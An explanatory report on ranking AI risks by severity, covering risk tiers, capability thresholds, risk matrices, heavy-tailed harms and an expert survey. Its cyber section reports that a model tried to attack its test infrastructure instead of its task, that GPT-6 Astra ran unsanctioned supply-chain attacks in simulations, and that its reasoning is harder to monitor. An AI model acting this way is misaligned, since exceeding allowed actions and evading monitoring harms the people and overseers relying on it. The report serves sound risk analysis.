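# Ranking the risks of general-purpose AI by severity, and how self-improving AI unsettles risk tiers

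## What it means to rank AI risks

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and research. Claude, GPT and Gemini are examples. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. Worries about general-purpose AI include fraud, bad medical advice, lost jobs, computer break-ins, help with weapons, and systems that nobody can stop. Governments and companies cannot work equally hard on all of these risks, so they rank them or sort AI systems into tiers that call for stronger or weaker precautions.

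The vocabulary for ranking AI risks comes from older fields of safety. A harm is a bad outcome for someone, such as an injury, a financial loss or a violated right. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is the probability that it happens within a stated period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". It distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is any event or activity that could cause harm.

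A kitchen shows how hazard, harm, likelihood and severity differ. Over a year of cooking, a cut finger is close to certain, but it heals in a week. A fire that destroys the house is very unlikely, but it could kill everyone inside. Someone who considered only likelihood would buy plasters and no smoke alarm. In the case of the fire, a pan of hot oil is the hazard and the burned house is the harm. Watching the pan lowers the likelihood of a fire, while the alarm mostly lowers the severity, because people get out in time. Any estimate of likelihood must also specify a period, such as tonight or the next forty years.

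AI risks have the same parts, but those parts are harder to measure. The experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* had to judge harm in ten areas, from physical injury and property damage to privacy and democratic norms, and no natural unit covers them all.

### Taxonomies, rankings and tiers

A risk taxonomy divides risks into kinds. Bengio and colleagues use three: malicious use, in which someone turns AI to a harmful end; malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in ways nobody intended; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. Cyberattacks belong under malicious use. Loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, belongs under malfunctions. These categories don't indicate which of the two is worse, and neither does the order of the chapters, though a hurried reader could mistake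 it for a ranking.

A risk ranking takes a list of risks and adds judgements about which are more serious. The MIT researchers took 24 risks, grouped into seven domains, from a catalogue called the AI Risk Repository, and asked 272 experts how much harm each could do by 2030. The five with the most severe expected harms were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. A ranking depends on how its taxonomy divides the risks. The entry for weapons and cyberattacks combines hacking with autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a combined entry can rank high because of its worst member, so its position does not show where hacking would rank alone.

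A risk tier is one of a small number of ordered levels, usually with duties attached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity, and a model that reaches Critical needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release. (Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as security, refusals, monitoring and limits on access.) Tiers lose detail, since a model just over the line gets the same label as one far beyond it. But a tier usually obliges someone to act, which fifth place in the MIT list does not.

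A risk's type and its severity are easy to confuse because different documents use the same terms differently. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for a type of risk that could be mild or grave. They point out that in the European Union's AI Act, the phrase means a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact, so the Act's definition already includes a judgement of severity. Readers who miss this difference may mistake Bengio and colleagues' category for a severity rating.

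### Four things a grade can be about

Schemes also differ in what they grade, which may be a type of risk, a use of AI, a capability (something a model can do), or a whole model. The grades for these can differ widely, as AI help with cyberattacks shows. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a well-documented case.

AI-assisted cyberattack ranks high as a type of risk. The MIT panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks above 10% by 2030, even if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were more guarded. They found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI, but could not tell whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, partly because better detection also raises the number recorded. Evidence that a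 harm is happening does not show that it is severe, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses both kinds of evidence for each key risk. A grade for a whole type of risk covers every model, attacker and defender, so it would hardly change if one company withdrew one product.

Nearly identical technical work can get opposite grades depending on its use. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software is a service if the hospital asked for it, but the start of a crime if the request came from an extortionist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tries to separate such uses. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, set tighter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, and planned wider access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This is difficult because the purpose of a request is seldom clear. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round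 its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also expects the safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which overly aggressive restrictions hamper defenders.

A capability grade measures what a model can do, regardless of purpose. To grade models this way, developers write capability thresholds, which describe the levels of ability at which they judge a model to need stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions.

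- The model can, with no human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems.
- The model can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, starting from only a broad goal.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold after automated tests and expert assessments. In the expert assessments, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

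Outside testers agree that the ability rose sharply, but Astra reached the top of one tester's scale and not the other's. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Astra and its successor got through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The security company Irregular sorts its challenges on real software and hardware into four levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, while neither model solved an Elite one. The difficulty labels may be unreliable, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. That may be noise, or difficulty for people may be a poor guide to difficulty for a model. Scores also depend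 on test conditions, since AISI has found that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability.

Grading the whole model means asking what it would do with its safeguards on, in the hands of the people who will have access to it. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' practices, separates this question from capability. It describes one kind of threshold for abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no further safeguards, and another for whether the safeguarded model is acceptable to deploy or train further. Astra crossed the capability threshold, but OpenAI released it after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its tests, so its result is strong evidence about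 the capability but much weaker evidence about the public product.

The grade should also reflect the model's own conduct, on which the evidence is mixed. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. But later in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. A single grade has to combine all these findings, and two careful assessors could weigh them differently.

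Someone can therefore consistently believe that AI-enabled cyberattack is among the gravest AI risks, that a hospital's security team should have Astra, that Astra's hacking ability belongs in the top tier, and that the safeguarded product was fit for release. They can also reject only the last claim. Calling Astra "a Critical model" obscures the question of whether it was fit for release, because the label describes its cybersecurity capability and not the risk that remains with safeguards on.

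### What rankings are for

The most obvious reason to rank AI risks is to decide how to divide attention and money among them. Bengio and colleagues write that governments started the work behind the *International AI Safety Report* so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". The Frontier Model Forum gives the same reason for companies to sort risks by severity and scale, and *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence*, the paper behind the MIT survey, starts from the premise that effective risk management requires prioritisation. A rough order is often enough for this purpose. A ministry that can fund three programmes needs to know the top few risks, but not whether the eleventh is worse than the twelfth.

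To trigger safeguards, a ranking needs a threshold and an agreement beforehand about what happens when a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI confirmed the grade on September 1. In the weeks around those dates, it delayed parts of the model's development and release, tightened the isolation of its systems, encrypted saved copies of the model, and introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The Frontier Model Forum argues that such "if-then" rules guard against both paying for safeguards long before anyone needs them and adding them too late. The Astra case suggests that these rules also let a company act when it cannot rule out a capability, without waiting for proof.

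Rankings also let institutions compare their judgements, but only if they use the same definitions, and often they don't. The UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The MIT panel's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The two death tolls differ by a factor of a thousand, so two institutions may disagree about whether AI could be "catastrophic" even if they expect the same harm from it.

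### Grades that go out of date

A risk grade reflects what AI could do when the grade was assigned, and in cybersecurity grades have quickly gone out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December 1 the two Astra models had beaten a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. These were simulations, and a real company may be harder to break into. AISI also had to revise its estimates of how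 fast AI's cyber capabilities were improving. In November 2025 it calculated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems, would make this ageing harder to manage. It is recursive if each improved system speeds up the next improvement. The cyber results alone do not show that either is happening, since human research, money and computing power can also produce fast progress. But an assessor grades one system at one moment. If that system then helps its developer build better tools for it, or a better successor, the abilities behind the grade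 may change before the next assessment, and a gap between assessments that was short enough last year may be too long this year. The Frontier Model Forum counts rapid self-improvement among the severe risks because it could reduce the time available to deal with all the others. Self-improvement also makes it less clear what an assessor should examine, because a model with modest hacking skills could correctly be placed in a low cybersecurity tier while doing much of the work that produces a model in the highest tier.

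## How severity is measured, and when risks can be put in order

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. The product, called the expected harm, is the average loss over a very large number of similar cases. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a medical example. If a language model has a 1% chance of giving incorrect advice in a consultation, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. Nearly all consultations cost nothing and a few cost a great deal, but an insurer covering thousands of them could set its premiums from the average.

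Expected harm makes very different risks comparable. Suppose Risk A has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and Risk B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. A's expected harm is 100 deaths a year and B's is 1,000, so B ranks higher. But over thirty years A has a 96% chance of happening at least once and B has a 0.3% chance, so an official could neglect B for a whole career and see nothing go wrong.

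The order also depends on B's probability, which nobody can measure directly if B is a new kind of catastrophe. Suppose analysts know only that it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. B's expected harm is then between 10 and 10,000 deaths a year, which makes B anywhere from a tenth as serious as A to a hundred times as serious. The two risks are equal when B's probability is 1 in 100,000, so analysts can rank them if they know whether the probability is above or below that figure. Evidence that it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 would put B above A, despite the remaining tenfold uncertainty. A narrower range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 50,000 would leave the order unsettled because it includes 1 in 100,000.

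Estimates for real catastrophes vary at least as much. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century from negligible to more than 80%. It calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", with little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling behind any figure. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics and a group of concerned experts differed by a factor of 250 on the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe.

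Lohn argues that a single probability hides how much of an estimate rests on evidence and how much on ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to give one probability, you might reasonably say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. Similarly, two experts could both give a 25% chance of catastrophe for different reasons. One might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The other might have 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. Only the first expert has much basis for ranking AI catastrophe above or below another risk.

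### Risk matrices

Analysts who lack numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high, and usually a colour from green to red. Public bodies use matrices in fields such as road building and drinking water. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts them as one format for a risk estimate, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

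A risk matrix's ratings can put risks in the wrong order, even though the matrix looks like a rough version of expected harm. The smallest possible example is a two-by-two matrix, with probability and severity each on a scale from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5.

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Probability below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

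A risk with probability 0.45 and severity 0.45 gets a low rating, while one with probability 0.05 and severity 0.95 gets a medium rating. But the low-rated risk has an expected harm of about 0.20, roughly four times the medium-rated risk's 0.05.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such reversals can be the norm. They are most common when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Suppose probability always equals 0.75 minus severity. Every risk in the medium cells then has an expected harm of at most 0.125, while every risk in the low cell has more. The matrix gets every comparison between low and medium wrong, while random guessing would get half of them right. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI risks plausibly fit this pattern if catastrophes are rare, since chatbots make small mistakes all the time.

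Cox found three other problems. Typical matrices have poor resolution, so they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Their categories are a poor guide to spending. Their inputs also depend on subjective judgement, so two users can give the same risks opposite ratings.

Finer grids reduce the errors but can't remove them, because risks with the same expected harm lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, while the cell borders are vertical or horizontal. Cox therefore required only that every red risk be worse than every green one, that a small increase not take a risk straight from green to red, and that risks of equal size share a colour at least at the extremes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why these rules allow only one colouring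 of a three-by-three grid. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

This is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophe. The bottom row, which holds the least likely risks, has to be green however severe they are, because it includes probabilities close to zero. Extinction can therefore get the same colour as a nuisance, and colouring the "very unlikely, catastrophic" corner yellow would break the rules. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, point out that the UK Met Office's matrix does have yellow cells in its bottom row. Taken literally, these would mean a permanent warning, since severe weather is always at least "unlikely". In practice, forecasters wait for some small positive likelihood before issuing a warning, which works because computer models supply the probability. For AI, people disagree about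 whether the probability is above any such minimum.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested how much these faults matter in practice by applying a matrix to twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. The more severe infections tended to be rarer (a correlation of −0.81), yet every infection rated medium had a higher expected harm than every infection rated low. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Poor resolution was a more obvious problem, since the low category held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them. The test is limited because the researchers assigned the severity scores themselves, from 10 to 100,000.

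Some organisations number their likelihood and severity categories and multiply the numbers, which can distort the ranking. Suppose each step on two five-point scales stands for a tenfold increase. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while one with likelihood 3 and severity 3 scores 9, even though their expected harms are the same. The method therefore underrates the rare, severe risks that many AI assessments are meant to identify. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems, including this kind of arithmetic, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

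That advice assumes that the quantities are available. Defenders of matrices value them mainly as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, writes that the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. Matrices may be less good at informing people who weren't part of that discussion. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, found that matrices were not always better than plain text, though labels that reflected the unequal steps between categories helped.

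### Heavy tails

A matrix cell also gives a risk a single severity, although most risks cover a range of outcomes. Taggart and Wilke compare two forecasts. The first gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, and the second gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. If warnings start at 10% and forecasters check each category separately, only the milder forecast triggers one. Overlapping categories, such as "at least moderate" and "at least severe", solve this problem. The first forecast then gives a 27% chance of at least moderate weather, and a rise in likelihood or severity can never lower the warning. An assessor of AI risk could likewise estimate the chance of at least a thousand deaths, at least a million, and so on.

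Estimates in this form also show how quickly the probability falls as the losses grow. If it falls slowly, the losses have a heavy tail, and rare events account for much of the average. Asteroids are an example with unusually good data. Willis and colleagues estimate that a 30-metre asteroid, which could devastate a city, hits about once in 100 years. A 300-metre asteroid, which could devastate a country, hits about once in 100,000 years, and a 3,000-metre one, with global effects, about once in 10 million years. Suppose, for illustration, that these impacts kill 10,000 people, 10 million and 1 billion. Each size then contributes 100 expected deaths a year, for a total of 300. An average based on a typical century would include only the small asteroids and miss two thirds of the risk.

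Heavy tails also make averages hard to estimate. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy-tailed losses, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. The average is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. If m is 1,000 deaths and α falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the median rises only from about 1,590 deaths to 1,880, but the average rises from 3,000 to 11,000. An analyst could learn a lot about the median from years of ordinary incidents, but little about the average. The world's population limits any real death toll, so the real average is finite, but it still depends heavily on events that nobody has seen.

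There are reasons to expect a heavy tail for some AI risks. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists features of hazards that can escalate, including self-propagation, cascading effects and the ability to bypass established response and recovery. Losses from such hazards multiply instead of adding up, which tends to produce heavy tails. But nobody can estimate α for these AI risks, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the craters and telescope surveys behind the asteroid figures.

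Analysts can report something other than the average, but the choice of summary may reverse a ranking. Ziosi and colleagues mention two measures common in finance among the options, value at risk and conditional value at risk. At the 99% level, value at risk is the loss that a year has only a 1% chance of exceeding, and conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. With the original figures for Risks A and B, value at risk is 1,000 deaths for A and zero for B, because B happens far less often than one year in a hundred. Conditional value at risk is still 1,000 for A but 100,000 for B. A therefore ranks higher by value at risk and B by conditional value at risk, though neither ranking is a mistake.

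### What one severity scale has to combine

So far the examples have counted only deaths. Established safety rules often do the same, or cover a single type of accident, and this works because everyone knows which outcome each rule covers. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. UK nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

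General-purpose AI can cause many kinds of harm. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which Emergo by UL quotes in its guidance to medical-device makers, covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". A RAND brief on global catastrophes lists mortality, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capability. Anyone building a severity scale that covers all of these harms has to decide how many dollars of damage, or how many rights violations, are as bad as one death.

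Institutions set exchange rates between deaths and economic damage even when they don't intend to. If the deaths and the damage in the MIT panel's examples of catastrophe are equally bad, dividing the damage by the deaths gives $100,000 per death. The same calculation for the UK's National Risk Register gives at least £10 million. Neither institution presents these figures as a price on life, and the thresholds may be round numbers that nobody compared. But anyone who sorts risks by the thresholds applies the exchange rate, and a financial crash will rank much higher relative to an epidemic on the MIT scale than on the British one.

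Violations of rights are even harder to convert. If an AI system wrongly rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity, an assessor can count the applicants and estimate their lost wages, but that estimate doesn't measure the injustice. Ziosi and colleagues write that discrimination and other human-rights harms are difficult to capture even with rough, qualitative scales. A ranking can leave out such harms because they don't fit its units, even if no one judged them minor.

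Severity also depends on whether the harm is reversible, how widely it spreads and how fast it arrives. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can recall a published genome of a dangerous virus. Breadth matters beyond the number of victims, because neighbouring towns can help a flooded town unless they are flooded too. Faster harm gives people less chance to respond. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent and reach, without first combining the dimensions into one score.

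One AI developer did merge them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its formula, which gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The formula gives weight to reversibility and speed but has no separate term for the number of people harmed, though the accompanying text mentions whether a hazard is localised. Adding duration to speed of onset assumes that a point on one scale matters as much as a point on the other. Any such formula may also count speed twice if the estimate of harm already allows for the time people have to react.

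### Partial orders

A single scale isn't necessary for every comparison. The table describes three invented incidents.

| Incident | Deaths | Damage | People whose rights it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a hospital network | 40 | $500 million | 10,000 |
| Faulty benefits system | 5 | $200 million | 300,000 |
| Attack on one clinic | 2 | $5 million | 1,000 |

The clinic attack is the least severe in every column, so it comes last whatever weights an assessor gives to lives, money and rights. The order of the other two depends on the weights. Leaving money aside, the benefits failure is worse if wrongly cutting off one person's income is a thousandth as bad as a death, and the hospital attack is worse if cutting off that income is only a ten-thousandth as bad. Without fixed weights, an assessor has what mathematicians call a partial order, which ranks some pairs but not others, without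 contradictions.

Two risks aren't necessarily equal just because an assessor can't rank them. If the hospital attack and the benefits failure were equally bad, one more death at the hospital would make the attack worse than the failure. But an assessor who can't weigh lives against rights still couldn't say which was worse after that forty-first death. A numbered list, or a tier that puts both incidents in "level 3", hides the difference between risks that are equal and risks that can't be ranked.

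Uncertain probabilities also create partial orders. Suppose a third risk, C, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Its expected harm is one death a year, so it ranks below A, and below B even at the bottom of B's range. A government with money for two programmes can leave out C without deciding whether A or B is worse.

Willis and colleagues assess the consequences, likelihood and quality of evidence separately for six hazards, from AI to supervolcanoes, but don't rank them. A study described in PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares AI with solar flares, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and concludes that AI most likely poses the highest risk, while conceding that AI's dynamics are the hardest of the four to predict. That conclusion could be right, but reaching it from the evidence Willis and colleagues found would require a lot of judgement.

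To test how much disagreement about severity would change a complete ranking, *AI Harmonics* (2025) randomly swaps pairs of levels in its severity order. Its ranking of harm categories stayed nearly the same after as many as five swaps. This result is encouraging for rough rankings, but real disagreements aren't random. Someone who puts extinction above everything, or rights above money, moves many entries in the same direction at once. A ranking that barely changes with the severity order may also depend mostly on something else, such as how the harms are distributed.

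### Which harms should come first

Some disagreements about ranking would remain even if measurement were perfect, because they are about what matters. One view gives priority to existential risks, which are risks of outcomes that would kill everyone or permanently end humanity's potential to thrive. Kasirzadeh names the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord as leading representatives. Expected harm alone strongly supports this view. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. Extinction is also irreversible, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

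Many who hold this view also count the future generations that would never exist, which makes the total far larger and the ranking fragile. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it amounts to a million expected lives lost, so a guess that no evidence can check would outrank almost any harm that people can observe. Whether to count people who may never exist is a disputed ethical question that a better risk model would not settle.

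Others give priority to harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and manipulation. Kasirzadeh illustrates the divide with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Timnit Gebru. In a 2023 interview, Hinton said his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The better case for putting present harms first is that their victims have a claim on those who are harming them, and that remedies for these harms are easier to test. Certainty can't justify the priority by itself, since expected harm already gives full weight to certainty. Supporters can also point out that rankings based on deaths and dollars undercount violations of rights.

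Kasirzadeh proposes that catastrophe can accumulate from smaller harms. On what she calls the decisive view, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative view, many lesser disruptions interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. She imagines the world of 2040 after years of manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses, each of which makes the others harder to contain. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the Willis study, raised a similar worry at a RAND event, comparing AI to climate change and calling it a possible "slow-moving catastrophe".

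This is mainly a claim about causes, not values, so someone who cares only about extinction could accept it and conclude that surveillance or disinformation deserves a higher rank. Suppose a harm kills ten people a year but also raises the yearly chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million. The second effect adds 800 expected deaths a year, far more than the first. Nobody can measure a change that small, and Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment that shows how such a collapse could happen, not how likely it is. Still, any list that scores each risk separately leaves out the effect of one risk on another. Willis and colleagues similarly expect AI to amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which have their own rows in the table.

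### When a rough order is enough

The best argument for ranking risks despite these difficulties is that people set priorities anyway. A safety team that spends most of its year testing for help with biological weapons has judged that risk a priority, whether or not it wrote this down. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) complain that current methods often rest on "undocumented assumptions about risk priorities". If the ranking is explicit, critics can at least correct its mistakes, such as an implausible exchange rate between money and lives.

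The argument is right that refusing to rank risks doesn't avoid the choice between them. But a severity ranking isn't enough to make that choice, because it leaves out what can be done about each risk. In the earlier example, Risks A and B had 100 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. If a given budget could prevent half the deaths from A or 1% of those from B, it would save 50 lives a year if spent on A and 10 if spent on B, so the money should go to A, the lower-ranked risk. This is why Cox warned against basing spending on a matrix's categories.

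A good decision doesn't always require ranking the risks. In the version where B's expected harm could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 deaths a year, a government might be able to afford only one of three programmes. The first prevents half of A and saves 50 lives a year. The second prevents a tenth of B and saves between 1 and 1,000. The third improves emergency care, prevents 30% of the deaths from both, and saves between 33 and 3,030. The third is the best choice unless B is close to the bottom of its range, and even then it saves at most 17 fewer lives a year than the first. Robust decision-making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, similarly tests each option against many plausible futures. Ziosi and colleagues caution that the method's value for frontier AI is largely untested.

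A rough order is most useful for decisions that are easy to revise, such as which risks to investigate first. It's less suitable for deciding that a risk is acceptable, since that requires an estimate of the risk's size, not just its rank. Frontier developers mostly lack such estimates and use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Willis and colleagues recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, detailed plans where the evidence supports them, and adaptable strategies where the uncertainty will remain.

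## How experts rank AI risks when asked

When there are too few past cases to calculate a probability, researchers can ask specialists to estimate one. The MIT study did this for 24 AI risks. According to *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence*, most earlier surveys asked about the danger from AI as a whole, so they couldn't show whether specialists expect more harm from hacking or from job losses.

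### How the study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. This can clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question and makes it harder for prominent people to sway the rest. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may have encouraged people to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

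The researchers emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals. They also asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and let people nominate themselves through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to the field. Of the 826 people invited by direct email or through a colleague, 163 took part. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe. The panel included 102 experts from universities and nine from frontier AI companies.

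Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of potential raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no further AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

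MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm. The table condenses nine of them and omits property damage, which uses the same dollar ranges as financial loss.

| Kind of harm | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Minor injuries at most | Worse injuries, no deaths | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
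| Infrastructure | Brief local disruption at most | Moderate to significant local disruption | Regional disruption or failure of critical services | Regional to national collapse | Continental to global collapse |
| Financial loss | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Environment | Minor, reversible damage at most | Damage that is at least partly reversible | Long-term or ecosystem-level damage | Ecosystem collapse or irreversible habitat loss | Continental devastation to global collapse |
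| Toxic content | Moderately offensive at most | Highly offensive content, or misinformation affecting thousands | Harassment or incitement affecting thousands | Large coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |
| Unequal treatment | Noticeable bias at most | Clear to systemic discrimination | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Systemic oppression worldwide |
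| Human and civil rights | Limited restrictions at most | Significant restrictions on thousands | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Abolition of rights, or a global rights catastrophe |
| Democratic norms | Minor violations at most | Election interference and misinformation campaigns | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
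| Privacy | Contained breach of basic data at most | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Breach affecting up to 1 million | Breach affecting over 1 million, up to society-wide loss of privacy | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts used the highest level that applied, so a risk that kills nobody can still be rated catastrophic because of its cost. The financial scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cost more than that each year. One panellist asked which level to use for losses in the gap.

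### How the order changes with the measure

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* converts the 100 points into a single score, called expected severity, by numbering the levels from 1 to 5, multiplying each number by the probability of that level, and adding the results. The next table compares this score with the average probability of catastrophe. The first five risks are the top five by expected severity. The paper gives only rounded figures for the last two.

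| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
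| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
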